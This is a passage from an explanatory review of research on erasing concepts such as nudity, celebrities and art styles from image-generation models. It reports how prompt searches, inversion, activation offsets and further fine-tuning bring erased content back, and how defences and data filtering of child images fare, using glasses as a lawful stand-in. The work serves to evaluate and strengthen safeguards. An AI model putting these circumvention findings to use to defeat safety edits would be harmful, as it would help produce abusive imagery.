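For random noise, this value is about 23,250 and rarely differs from that by more than a few hundred. If the value is much higher, the model would almost never start from that noise by chance. A much lower value is also suspect. An input of all zeros, for example, is the single most probable point, but it produces poor pictures because the model never trained on anything like it.

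To judge a whole set of pictures, Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how far the likelihoods of the pictures' starting noise were from those of real random noise. They divided this distance for pictures of the erased concept by the same distance for everyday photographs. A ratio near 1 means the erased concept is about as easy to reach as everyday content, and a large ratio means the edit has pushed it out of reach.

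By this ratio, four of the edits hardly moved the concept of nudity. The ratio was 1.37 in the unedited model, 1.37 after UCE, 1.39 after both SalUn and AdvUnlearn (a method trained against hostile prompts), and 1.45 after ESD. A detector found nudity in every regenerated picture.

The ratio can be misleading when an edit damages everything. A method called EraseDiff moved the starting noise for nude pictures to about five times its original distance from real random noise, and the noise for everyday photographs to about fourteen times its original distance. Because the noise for everyday photographs was displaced so much more, the ratio fell to 0.54, which makes it look as if nudity had become easier to reach than everyday content.

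Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten well-separated starting points for each of five pictures per concept. For nudity, the detector still flagged 98–100% of the resulting images. An eraser that blocked one starting point would leave the others open, and the researchers suggest that complete erasure may be intractable.

They also considered whether inversion is powerful enough to regenerate pictures of things a model has never learned. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and inverted the result in a model from which churches had been erased. The model regenerated the shuffled picture, though the squared error was roughly 13 times as large as for the intact church, and the starting noise was less likely. So inversion partly works even on pictures unlike anything the model has learned, though it works better on familiar ones. An ordinary photograph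 of an unfamiliar thing should be easier to regenerate than a shuffled one. To measure how much easier, the researchers would have needed a model that had never seen the concept, but they compared the erased models only with the unedited one.

### Adding the original model's responses

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) act on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it makes a picture. Their test, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a long list of activations as a combination of a few "features". A feature might respond to fur or to a particular kind of brushstroke.

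The researchers compare the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with and without the concept. They identify features that respond to the concept in the original model but more weakly in the erased one. They then add the original model's average response on those features to the erased model's activations as a constant offset, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. As a control, they add an offset of the same size on randomly chosen features.

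In five models, each edited with a different method (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE or the newer SPEED), nudity returned in 48–77% of pictures with the original model's directions and in 0–6% with random ones. The unedited model produced nudity in 91%. The 48% figure was for ESD-u, the only one of the five methods that doesn't change the cross-attention layers.

Everyday objects mostly came back too. Objects and nudity met the researchers' standard for recovery in 26 of 28 combinations of concept and eraser, but art styles and copyrighted characters or logos met it in only 14 of 39. Monet's style never returned, and Van Gogh's returned in at most 15% of pictures. Seurat's returned in 55–94%, though the detector may have responded partly to dots of paint in general.

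When Shi and colleagues added the average difference across all activations, instead of a few selected features, the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner returned more often. Styles may be spread over more features than the selected-feature test uses, so that test doesn't establish that erasure removes styles more thoroughly than nudity.

The main results also need confirmation. The researchers call them exploratory because they had already seen results from the test scenes when they made some of their choices. For each test, they tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and reported the better result. Each percentage comes from at most 40 pictures of one type of scene. In a fresh test with the procedure fixed in advance, cats returned in 7 of 48 pictures (15%) after UCE, compared with 76% in the exploratory results. Random directions brought back none. In a second fresh test, on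 a newer image model called FLUX, a dog breed returned in 11 of 48 pictures, but random directions brought it back in 8. Neither fresh test covered nudity, so the true figure for nudity may be well below 48–77%.

As a way to get sexual images the method would be pointless, since it requires the original model, which already makes them.

### What the tests supply

Most of these tests give the erased model some information about the concept. If the model then generates the concept, it may have retained it, or it may only be good at using that information.

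| Test | What the tester supplies |
|---|---|
| Prompt in other ordinary words | Only the words |
| Added noise | Nothing, but a program picks the best of several attempts |
| Search over prompts | A string of words chosen because it works |
| Search over the text representation | Numbers fitted to example pictures |
| Filling in a hidden part | The rest of the picture |
| Finishing a begun picture | The original model's first steps |
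| Running the model backwards | A complete picture |
| SAE-Audit | The original model's response to the concept |

The objection weakens some of the most striking results. The search that raised UCE from 4.4% to 71.2% used example pictures of the erased object. Researchers first developed the underlying technique to personalise image models, by representing a user's own subject as a new "word". A model never trained on pictures of a French horn might also produce something like one after such a search.

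The controls in Shi and colleagues' study don't settle this either. Tests with random directions show that disturbing the model is not enough, and for nudity, directions taken from a different concept produced nothing. So the effect depends on what the added direction contains, which is the point of the objection. The direction could even bring out a concept that the prompt didn't mention. The researchers say it is still unresolved how much information remains after erasure.

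Tests that give the model little information are harder to dismiss. If a synonym brings a concept back, the knowledge has to come from the model, and tests by MACE's developers found that UCE left objects easier to generate by synonym than by name. The noise test adds very little information, since it chooses the best of several pictures, so its results of 22% for UCE, 28% for ESD-u and 31% for ESD-x are better evidence of avoidance than the much higher figures from the other tests. A prompt search supplies a little more, but a short string of words can't describe an unfamiliar object in much detail. It could still help a model put a concept together from familiar parts, which matters more for nudity than for a French horn.

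Comparing the erased model with one that never saw the concept would answer the objection. Researchers would erase Otto, the invented badger in the green waistcoat, from one model, train a matched model without him, and run the same test on both. If Otto returned in 60% of pictures from the erased model and 10% from the other, most of the effect would come from retained knowledge. If the figures were 60% and 55%, most of it would come from the hint in the test. None of the studies described here includes such a comparison.

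The control for SAE-Audit would need more care. Two models trained separately arrange their activations differently, so a direction from one could fail in the other for that reason alone. Researchers could avoid this problem by taking a model that has never seen Otto, training a copy of it to draw him, and then adding a direction from the copy to the untouched model.

The objection matters less for the practical standard of removal. An erased model fails that standard if a search finds any input that makes it produce the concept, wherever the information came from. But a model that had never seen the concept might also fail, so failure doesn't prove that the edit left the knowledge in place. SAE-Audit doesn't test this standard, because it changes the model's internal calculations instead of its input.

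### Erasers built to resist input search

Developers of newer erasure methods argue that the early methods failed because they blocked too few of the ways to produce the concept, so those failures don't show that fine-tuning can't remove an ability. RECE repeatedly finds text representations that would restore the concept and erases those too. AdvUnlearn searches during training for prompts that still work and trains the model on them. STEREO alternates between searching for such prompts and erasing the concept.

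In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods still target the wrong representation. Several related words can prompt a model to produce nudity, and the one a developer erases may lie at the edge of the group. When the researchers erased one word with ESD, the model's predictions changed substantially for its closest synonym but much less for other related words. AEGIS therefore searches for a representation near the centre of the group and trains the model to move away from it.

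Replacing ESD's usual target with the new one cut the success rate of one input search from 76.1% to 26.1%, and adding hostile prompts to the training cut it to 5.6%. The full method also limits changes to the weights to protect other concepts, and the search succeeded slightly more often against it, at 8.5%.

Li and colleagues tested several methods against three input searches for nudity. The table shows the most successful search against each.

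| Method | Highest success rate | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 16.7 | 31.1 |
| UCE | 93.6% | 17.1 | 30.9 |
| ESD | 87.9% | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| RECE | 87.3% | 17.6 | 29.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 19.3 | 29.0 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 18.3 | 28.6 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 33.6 | 28.7 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 17.4 | 30.3 |

RECE and AdvUnlearn barely beat the older methods here, despite their extra protection. SalUn resists well, but its FID doubles, so its pictures are much less realistic. AEGIS has the best result, with a modest loss of quality, but a search still succeeds in about one case in eight.

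Xiang and colleagues, who developed VisualErase, ran their own comparison with six searches over text and one that needs no text. The last works backwards from pictures, much as inversion does. They used the stricter judge of nudity described earlier, so the two tables can't be combined.

| Method | Highest of six text searches | Search without text | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 70.5% | 42.4% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
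| UCE | 14.8% | 41.5% | 14.3 | 26.4 |
| ESD | 46.5% | 39.0% | 13.6 | 25.6 |
| RECE | 21.8% | 41.5% | 14.5 | 26.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 49.3% | 44.9% | 15.4 | 24.1 |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 47.5% | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 47.5% | 31.1 | 23.7 |
| VisualErase | 0.1% | 0.0% | 15.5 | 26.6 |

The groups disagree sharply about AdvUnlearn, so no single figure for it is reliable yet. With the same search, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 64.8%, while Xiang and colleagues report 0.7%. The judge can explain part of the gap, since that search scored 100% on the unedited model in one study and 39.8% in the other. Li and colleagues also applied every method to the denoiser, but Xiang and colleagues' copy of AdvUnlearn may not have changed that part of the model.

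The text search got nudity from AdvUnlearn in 49.3% of cases but from the unedited model in only 3.5%. An edited model can't contain more knowledge of nudity than the original, so the success rate evidently doesn't directly measure how much knowledge remains.

The studies do agree that SalUn resists text searches but badly harms picture quality, and that STEREO does better than RECE or AdvUnlearn. The search without text, however, works about as well against all the older methods as against the unedited model. This fits the idea that hardening a model against text blocks more of the ways words can lead to the concept but leaves the model able to draw it. It isn't proof, because this search, too, starts from pictures that contain the concept.

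### Can an eraser escape the trade-off?

Chen, Wang and Li (2025), in *Bi-Erasing*, blame the loss of image quality on methods that only push the model away from pictures of the unwanted concept. As they strengthened ESD, input search succeeded less often, but beyond a certain point FID worsened sharply. They propose also pulling the model towards safe alternatives. In a pilot, pushing alone cut the success of input search from 91% to 48% and worsened FID from 14.75 to 15.87, while pushing and pulling together gave 57% and 15.48. In this pilot, adding the pull improved image quality but weakened resistance to input search, so the trade-off remained.

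VisualErase goes further, because it changes how the model treats the pictures themselves. Xiang and colleagues pair each picture that shows the concept with an edited copy that doesn't, such as the same person in clothes. They add noise to the first picture and train the model to denoise it into the second. The noise prediction that achieves this is

target = (noisy original − α × clean copy) / σ

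where α and σ are the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture. Suppose that one value is 1.0 in the original and 0.2 in the copy, that α is 0.8 and σ is 0.6, and that the added noise is 0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. An ordinary denoiser should predict 0.5, which leads back to 1.0. VisualErase trains it to predict (1.1 − 0.16) / 0.6 = 1.57, which leads to 0.2.

The method uses this target with both the picture's prompt and an empty prompt. In a further test, on Van Gogh's style, the search without text brought the style back in 66% of cases when the researchers trained only with the picture's prompt. Training only with an empty prompt cut this to 2%, and using both cut it to 0%. Adding a term to protect other content then improved FID from 22.0 to 14.7.

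They also applied the full training method to only the text-reading weights, the small part of the denoiser that UCE edits. The style still returned in 46% of cases. Because only the choice of weights changed, this is some of the clearest evidence that editing those weights alone leaves much of the ability in place.

For nudity, VisualErase reached 0% or close to it under all seven searches, with a small rise in FID and no loss in CLIP score. This is the best combination in the table and suggests that the trade-off may not be unavoidable. But the inventors produced these results themselves, using their own method of judging nudity, which counts strongly blurred pictures as successes.

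Even a true 0% wouldn't show that the edit had destroyed the model's knowledge of nudity. The edited model has learned to turn noisy nude pictures into clothed or blurred ones, so its weights must still respond differently to nudity than to other content. A model that had never seen nudity would lack that training and might complete some of the same noisy pictures as nudes. It could therefore do worse on this test than VisualErase, despite having less knowledge of nudity.

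## Does an erased ability return when the model is trained further?

An input search doesn't change an erased model's weights, so a model that withstands every search may still produce the erased content after further training. People often train open models further to add a character, a product or a drawing style, and most of them aren't trying to undo a safeguard. Some closed services also let customers train a model on their own pictures.

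If an erased concept returns after a user trains the model on pictures of it, the result means little without a comparison to a model that never saw the concept, because the new pictures may have taught it. They can't have supplied the concept if they don't contain it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this kind of return, after training on pictures without the concept, "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*.

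Suppose a developer erases Otto, the badger in the green waistcoat, and a user then trains the model on drawings of other animals. If Otto's name produces Otto again, some information about him must have survived the edit, because those drawings don't show what he looks like. A model that had never been trained on pictures of him would almost never draw him after the same training, so nobody needs to build one for comparison. The argument is weaker for nudity, because training on harmless pictures of people could make a model better at drawing bodies in general, and it might then be able to combine what it learned into a nude it couldn't draw before.

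### Erased celebrities come back

Suriyakumar and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then trained the resulting models on harmless pictures. They used ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn and EraseDiff, as well as SDD, which trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and SHS, which retrains the weights that matter most for the concept.

They set four tasks. In the first, they erased 100 celebrities, trained the model on pictures of other celebrities, and used a face classifier to check for the erased ones. In the second they erased the film character Iron Man, and in the third they erased cars, ships and birds together. The fourth, which they called "unsafe content", covered violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, but not sexual content.

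The table gives the percentage of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 that contained the erased content, before and after the harmless training.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Violence, hate, harassment, self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
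| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The celebrity results are the strongest evidence that erasure can leave an ability in the model. After erasure with EraseDiff, the classifier recognised none of the erased people, but after further training on other people's faces, it recognised them in 69.3% of pictures. Photographs of other actors don't show what a particular actor looks like, so the model must have kept information about the erased faces.

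Other parts of the table are less informative. SalUn had barely erased the three objects, so there was little to return. UCE's score for violence and the other unsafe categories was already about 65% before further training and hardly changed. The increase for MACE on Iron Man is no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers left out SDD on unsafe content because the edit had stopped the model from making usable pictures of anything.

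They also found that an erased object can appear when the prompt asks for something else. In one example, a model produced a car, which had been erased, when the prompt asked for an airplane, which the model was meant to keep. This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD in at least one of the object tasks, but not with SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff. If nudity behaves the same way, a person who trained a supposedly safe model on holiday photographs could get nude images without asking for them.

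Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence much worse for ESD but made no difference for the other six methods. Small training sets and short training runs could also be enough to bring a concept back.

### Why unrelated training can undo an edit

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which the denoiser is a single matrix. They assume that erasure worked perfectly, so the matrix has no effect in certain "erased directions". Further training changes the matrix along the gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces the error on the new pictures. If the gradient points even partly along an erased direction, training also changes the matrix in that direction.

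For example, suppose the erased direction is (1, 0) and a step of new training moves the weights by (0.28, 0.96). Most of that step is along the second coordinate, but it also moves the weights by 0.28 along the erased direction. The edit stays intact only if the new training is at an exact right angle to the erased direction, as (0, 1) is. In a model with hundreds of millions of weights, the directions for two tasks that both involve faces are unlikely to meet that condition.

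The researchers prove a lower limit for the part of the gradient that falls in the erased directions:

size of the erased part ≥ 2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

Here α is higher when the training picture has less noise, and √γ is the smallest overlap between the new training's directions and the erased ones. With an overlap of 0.28 and α = 0.5, the limit is about 0.40.

A second formula gives a lower limit on how far the weights move. It divides the first limit by αλ + (1 − α), where λ measures how much the new pictures vary along the erased directions. The weights move by at least 0.20 if λ is 3 and at least 0.66 if λ is 0.2. New pictures that hardly vary along an erased direction can therefore disturb it more than pictures that vary a lot along it.

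In this model, some disturbance is unavoidable wherever the directions overlap, but the formulas guarantee less. γ uses the smallest overlap, so both limits fall to zero if even one direction of the new training is unrelated to the erased concept.

The theory also doesn't explain how a particular face comes back. It assumes that the matrix has no effect in the erased directions, which would be equally true if the model had never learned anything there. It therefore predicts the same movement in both cases, although only an erased model could recover an actor's face from pictures of other people. The face must survive somewhere that the simplified model leaves out, for example in weights that the edit didn't touch. The researchers say it is an open question whether their analysis extends to real, non-linear models.

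### What happens to nudity

Three other groups tested sexual content. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion with ESD and then trained the model on pictures of cartoon creatures. When both the erasure and the later training used small add-ons (LoRAs), the share of nude pictures rose from 0.74% to 5.78%. When both changed the whole model, it rose from 1.80% to 2.88%. Nudity remained uncommon in both cases.

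Unsafe pictures became more common early in the training, before the model had picked up the cartoon style, even though the training data had many examples of that style and no unsafe pictures. Kim and colleagues think the weights first move back towards their state before erasure. As evidence, they subtracted the changes made by the later training from the original model, and it then produced less nudity. The later training had apparently done something like the reverse of the safety edit.

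They saw a similar effect with a harmless feature, artists' signatures, in FLUX.1, a newer open model. When prompts asked for a signature, 3% of pictures had one before the model was trained on cartoons and 25% did afterwards, although the cartoons had no signatures. The developer has not said how much safety training the model received, so this may not be an erased concept returning.

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of further training on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It measured the percentage of nude pictures at several points during training, and the table gives the highest. The unedited model produced nudity in 97.2% of its pictures.

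| Method | After erasure | After harmless training | After training on nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3 | 14.8 | 53.5 |
| ESD-u, stronger setting | 3.5 | 7.7 | 38.7 |
| ESD on all weights, stronger setting | 6.3 | 18.3 | 60.6 |
| SDD | 1.4 | 18.3 | 57.0 |
| UCE | 16.9 | 26.8 | 57.7 |
| RECE | 4.9 | 9.9 | 22.5 |

Nudity increased after harmless training in all six models but stayed far below its original level. Every score is a multiple of 1/142, which suggests that each test used only 142 pictures. RECE would then have gone from 7 pictures to 14, and SDD from 2 to 26. With so few pictures, small differences between methods don't mean much, but an increase in all six models is unlikely to be due to chance.

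*Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect, in which models edited with leading methods can become almost as harmful as they were before the edit after training on purely harmless data. The choice of pictures may explain some of the disagreement, because Kim and colleagues found that an erased concept returns more strongly when the new pictures are more similar to it. Training on portraits of people would then be riskier than training on cartoon creatures.

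Resurgence also matters for closed services that let customers train a model. Kim and colleagues point out that these services screen customers' pictures for harmful content. The screening can't prevent resurgence, because the pictures that cause it are harmless.

### Training on the erased concept itself

An erased ability returns faster and more completely when the model is trained on pictures of the erased concept than when it is trained on harmless pictures. In Gao and colleagues' tests, nudity appeared in 23–61% of generated pictures after training on nudity, compared with 8–27% after harmless training.

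In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested two erasure methods, UCE and ESD, by directly retraining the models, assuming access to the weights. Brief retraining often brought erased concepts back with "substantial visual fidelity". They conclude that the two methods suppress a concept without eliminating it.

Liu and Zhang argue that an eraser changes the model's response to a limited set of prompts, which doesn't rule out the concept for other prompts or slightly different weights. They count a concept as removed only if no small change to the weights and the prompt gives it a probability above zero. That standard is too strict to separate an erased model from one that never knew the concept. One of their tests uses a personalisation technique, which people normally use to teach an image model a new subject, such as their own dog. They recognise this difficulty and describe a potential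 paradox between personalisation and erasure.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, erased Van Gogh's style from six models, then retrained them on new pictures in that style (direct retraining). They measured the share of the models' pictures in which a classifier did not detect the style.

| Method | Style absent after erasure | Style absent after retraining |
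|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 99% | 0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 72.5% |
| ESD, SPM, UCE, ConceptPrune | 43.5–90% | 1.5–18.5% |

CeFlune is the group's own method, so they had no reason to exaggerate its failure. It erases a concept by finding the parts of the model that respond most to it and retraining only those. Halfway through the further training, the style was already missing from only 6.5% of pictures. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that being able to restore a concept may be useful if the requirement to erase it changes. That might be true when the concept is an artist's style, but not when the erasure is a safeguard against abuse.

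AdvUnlearn did much better, although *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced it to resist hostile prompts rather than retraining. The published method edits the text encoder, and Li, Liu and colleagues retrained only parts of the denoiser. The edit may have survived because the retraining didn't change the text encoder, so the result may not hold for a user who trains the whole model.

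These results don't establish how much of the concept the erased models had kept, because the studies compare those models only with one another, with their own scores before retraining, or with the unedited model. To judge the Van Gogh result, researchers would also need to know how quickly a similar model learns to imitate a painter whose work it has never seen.

### Why resistance to one test doesn't carry over to another

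UCE withstood further training best in the MIT tests, but in the tests described earlier, an input search easily brought erased objects back. UCE changes only the text-reading weights, which could explain both results. An input search can find other inputs that still produce the erased concept, while training on pictures of other celebrities would do little to undo the edit because the captions never use the erased name.

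The choice of layers is not the whole explanation, because ESD also changed the cross-attention layers in most of the MIT tests, and the celebrities it erased still came back almost completely. After UCE, training only a small add-on brought nothing back, and training all the weights brought back a little. Suriyakumar and colleagues think UCE is more stable because it calculates an edit that links the name directly to a more general concept, such as "a person", while ESD reaches its edit through gradual training.

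UCE's removal of nudity weakens with further training. In Gao and colleagues' tests, training on harmless images raised the model's nudity score from 16.9% to 26.8%, and training directly on nudity raised it to 57.7%. Many words and situations can lead to nudity, so breaking the link between one word and its images protects less than it does for a celebrity's name.

CeFlune shows the opposite pattern to UCE. Li, Liu and colleagues attacked nine erasers through the model's inputs, and these attacks had the lowest average success rate against CeFlune, but direct retraining undid its erasure completely. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to test erasure against both input search and retraining.

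### Erasers built to resist retraining

Kim and colleagues' defence is to keep the safety edit separate from the rest of the model. They train it as an add-on, called a safety LoRA, and remove it before anyone trains the model on new pictures, so the new training can't learn to reverse it. Afterwards they put it back alongside the add-on from the new training. They report that this maintains safety better than ordinary further training, without making the model worse at the new task.

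This protects users who want the safeguard but would otherwise damage it by accident. It would also work for a service that trains models for its customers. It can't stop someone with open weights from leaving off the safety add-on.

Gao and colleagues try to make the model itself harder to retrain on nudity. Their technique, meta-unlearning, adds a second objective to an existing erasure method. During the edit, it simulates someone training the model on nudity, then adjusts the starting weights to make that training less effective. The adjustment slows relearning by making the gradient for nudity smaller. It also ties nudity to related harmless concepts, such as skin, so that relearning nudity damages those concepts.

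The tie between nudity and skin depends on the angle between their gradients. Suppose the gradient for nudity is (1, 0) and the gradient for skin is (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 0.6, so a training step that makes the model better at generating nudity also makes it better at generating skin. Meta-unlearning is designed to make the inner product negative, so that related concepts "self-destruct", as Gao and colleagues put it. If the gradient for skin becomes (−0.6, 0.8), the inner product is −0.6, and the same step makes the model worse at generating skin.

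In their own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the highest nudity scores after direct training were 15–49% with the defence and 23–61% without it. After harmless training, the highest scores were 4–8% with the defence and 8–27% without it. Some of this advantage existed before retraining, when five of the six models already produced less nudity with the defence. RECE allows a fairer comparison because it started from nearly the same level with the defence (4.2%) as without it (4.9%). Direct training raised its score to 15.5% with the defence and 22.5% without it.

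The defence therefore slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. Several scores were still rising when training ended. The self-destruction also partly wore off. In one test, the retrained model couldn't draw a recognisable woman at first, but it improved with further training, though the quality remained fairly low. The defence also did little against input search, which succeeded in 62.7% of cases against RECE with the defence and 64.8% without it.

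Pan, Gao and colleagues proposed an earlier defence in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*. It separates harmful from harmless content in the model's internal representation to make harmful abilities harder to recover. Li, Gu and colleagues tested it and found it only slightly better than existing erasers and noticeably worse at making ordinary pictures. They were comparing it with their own method, but this is one of the few tests of such a defence by a second group.

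Their method, ResAlign, also simulates later training, but it covers harmless training as well as training on the erased concept. It minimises

harm now + a × damage to other abilities + b × (harm after further training − harm now)

where a and b set the importance of the last two terms. An ordinary eraser leaves out the last term. ResAlign uses it to look for weights that are safe and also have safe surroundings, so that a user who moves the model a short distance doesn't reach a harmful version.

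Calculating that term requires knowing how a change to the current weights would affect the model after later training. Tracing this effect through every training step would take too much memory, so Li, Gu and colleagues instead treat the retrained model as a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying close to the starting weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and the new pictures fit best at 4. If training pulls the weight equally strongly toward both values, it ends at 2. If it had started at −1, it would have ended at 1.5, so moving the start by 1 moves the end by 0.5. The method uses this relation to choose the starting weights without tracking every training step. It also varies the simulated data and training method, because the developer can't know which ones users will choose.

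Li, Gu and colleagues, who developed ResAlign, report that in their own tests it stays safer after further training than earlier erasers, even when some of the new training images are harmful, and that it preserves ordinary image quality. The compromise in the calculation assumes that the retrained model stays close to where it started. That assumption is reasonable when a user adds a character or a style, but less so when someone keeps training until the safeguard fails.

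*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack that reverses leading unlearning methods based on fine-tuning. The team behind the attack also devised DiMUM, a defence based on memorisation that is more robust against it.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes an erasure method meant to slow relearning. Its theory assumes plain gradient descent, but people normally train large models with more elaborate algorithms, such as Adam. When the researchers used Adam to retrain erased versions of Stable Diffusion, their method delayed relearning about as much as existing erasure methods did, and the retrained models' pictures closely resembled the original model's.

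## Can a model make what was filtered out of its training data?

Creţu and colleagues ran the most direct test of data filtering so far. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data had been filtered. Tests of Stable Diffusion 2 couldn't show how well filtering works, because that model differed from its predecessor in other ways too. The study appeared in December 2025, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted it for 2026.

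The filter removed pictures of children and left everything else, including any sexual content. Child-safety organisations had recommended keeping pictures of children and sexual content separate in training data, but nobody had tested whether removing the pictures of children would stop a model from producing CSAM.

### A harmless stand-in

Researchers can't lawfully run this test on CSAM. US law defines it by two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. Creţu and colleagues replaced the second with glasses and tested whether a filtered model could still draw a child wearing glasses. Their filter removes images of children but leaves many images of adults with glasses, just as filtering children out of a real training set would leave adult sexual content. Glasses also change how recognisable a face is and how old a person seems.

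This stand-in can show whether a filter stops a model from drawing children, and whether the model can combine children with something it learned mostly from pictures of adults, but not how many attempts an offender would need. Glasses are a small object with a fixed place on the face, while the illegal material involves whole bodies and often no face. The researchers chose glasses because they assumed the two combinations work in a similar way, which they acknowledge they can't check.

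### What the filter missed

Large training sets contain too many pictures for people to check by hand, so a developer needs an automatic detector. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detectors. Some estimated the age of each face or body, some queried a general vision model, and some used only the caption. The researchers scored them on hand-labelled samples of 10,000 pictures from CC3M and 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of web pictures with human faces.

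On CC3M, the best detector caught 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child but also flagged 35.0% of those that didn't. It combined a vision model with a word list and flagged a picture if either gave a positive result. A vision model using only the picture caught 87.9% with 10.9% false alarms, so the extra six percentage points of detection roughly tripled the false alarms. The word list caused many of them because it also matched parts of words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

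A detection rate of 93.9% sounds high, but the CC3M collection had 2,267,817 pictures:

- About 41.9% show people, which is 950,000 pictures.
- About 16.9% of those show a child, which is 160,600.
- The detector misses 6.1% of those, which leaves about 9,800.

The filter removed about 617,000 pictures, or 27.2% of the collection. Only an estimated 151,000 of them showed a child, so roughly three in four were removed by mistake.

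The most accurate detector for LAION-Face needed too much compute, so the researchers used the same one as for CC3M. It caught 87.3% of the pictures of children and left about 519,000 among 34.3 million pictures. Commercial training sets are larger. Checking the 2.3 billion pictures behind the first Stable Diffusion one at a time would take about 10 years with the best detector for CC3M and 476 years with the best one for LAION-Face, though a developer could split the 10-year job among many machines.

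### Counting attempts

Creţu and colleagues trained two models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design on each collection, one with filtering and one without. The two models in each pair started from the same random weights. They trained only the denoiser from scratch and used a ready-made text encoder and autoencoder, as developers usually do.

They then recruited 1,135 people online to judge the results. Each rater saw 12 pictures and scored, from −3 to 3, how confident they were that each showed a child wearing glasses. A score of 1 or more, meaning at least slightly confident, counted as a success.

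The share of successes gives r, the chance that a single attempt works. The chance that all of n attempts fail is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)^n

The researchers measure difficulty as the smallest number of attempts, n, that gives at least a 0.95 chance of one or more successes. If each attempt has a success probability of r = 0.3, eight attempts give 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.942 and nine give 0.960, so n is 9.

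| Model and access | Attempts needed, CC3M | Attempts needed, LAION-Face | Mean apparent age, CC3M | Mean apparent age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, ordinary prompts | baseline | baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, ordinary prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automated search for prompts | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then trained further | baseline + 1 | baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

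With ordinary prompts, the filter lowered raters' confidence by 2.4 points on CC3M and 2.1 points on LAION-Face compared with the unfiltered models. Twelve attempts still correspond to a success rate of 22–24% per picture, so the filter came nowhere near removing the ability.

Creţu and colleagues calculate the total effort as t₁ + t₂ × Q, where t₁ is the time spent altering the model, t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts. For someone who only writes prompts, t₁ is zero, so if making and checking each picture takes ten seconds, 12 attempts take two minutes.

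The filter's clearest effect was on apparent age. After the researchers adjusted for style and quality, the children from the filtered models looked 7.9 years older on CC3M and 7.3 years older on LAION-Face. This is a weak safeguard, since a 15-year-old is still legally a child. But it makes the attempt counts less certain. When the average apparent age is 15, many pictures fall near the border between teenager and young adult, so a stricter panel might have counted fewer successes.

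Filtering the training data can hinder a user more on a closed service that also checks the model's pictures. Suppose an unfiltered model succeeds in 50% of attempts and a filtered one in 23%. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a user needs 5 attempts with the unfiltered model and 12 with the filtered one. If an output check blocks 90% of the successes from either model, the rates fall to 5% and 2.3%, and the user needs 59 attempts with the unfiltered model and 129 with the filtered one. The filter then adds 70 attempts instead of 7, and each one gives the service another chance to notice. Creţu and colleagues tested the filter without an output check, and they warn that a determined offender could spread the attempts over several accounts.

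### After further training

The filter gave almost no protection once someone had access to the weights. After brief training on the filtered-out concept, the CC3M model needed at most one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more than its own counterpart. Raters were still less confident by 0.9 points on CC3M and 0.4 on LAION-Face, and the children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models.

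The researchers also used personalisation to teach the models to depict three young actors who had become known only after the training sets were collected, then asked for pictures of them wearing glasses. Filtering had no significant effect on whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses or whether raters recognised the actor. This test used only 120 pictures and five raters from the research team, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The result is still plausible, because personalisation supplies what the filter removed.

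### What else the filter changed

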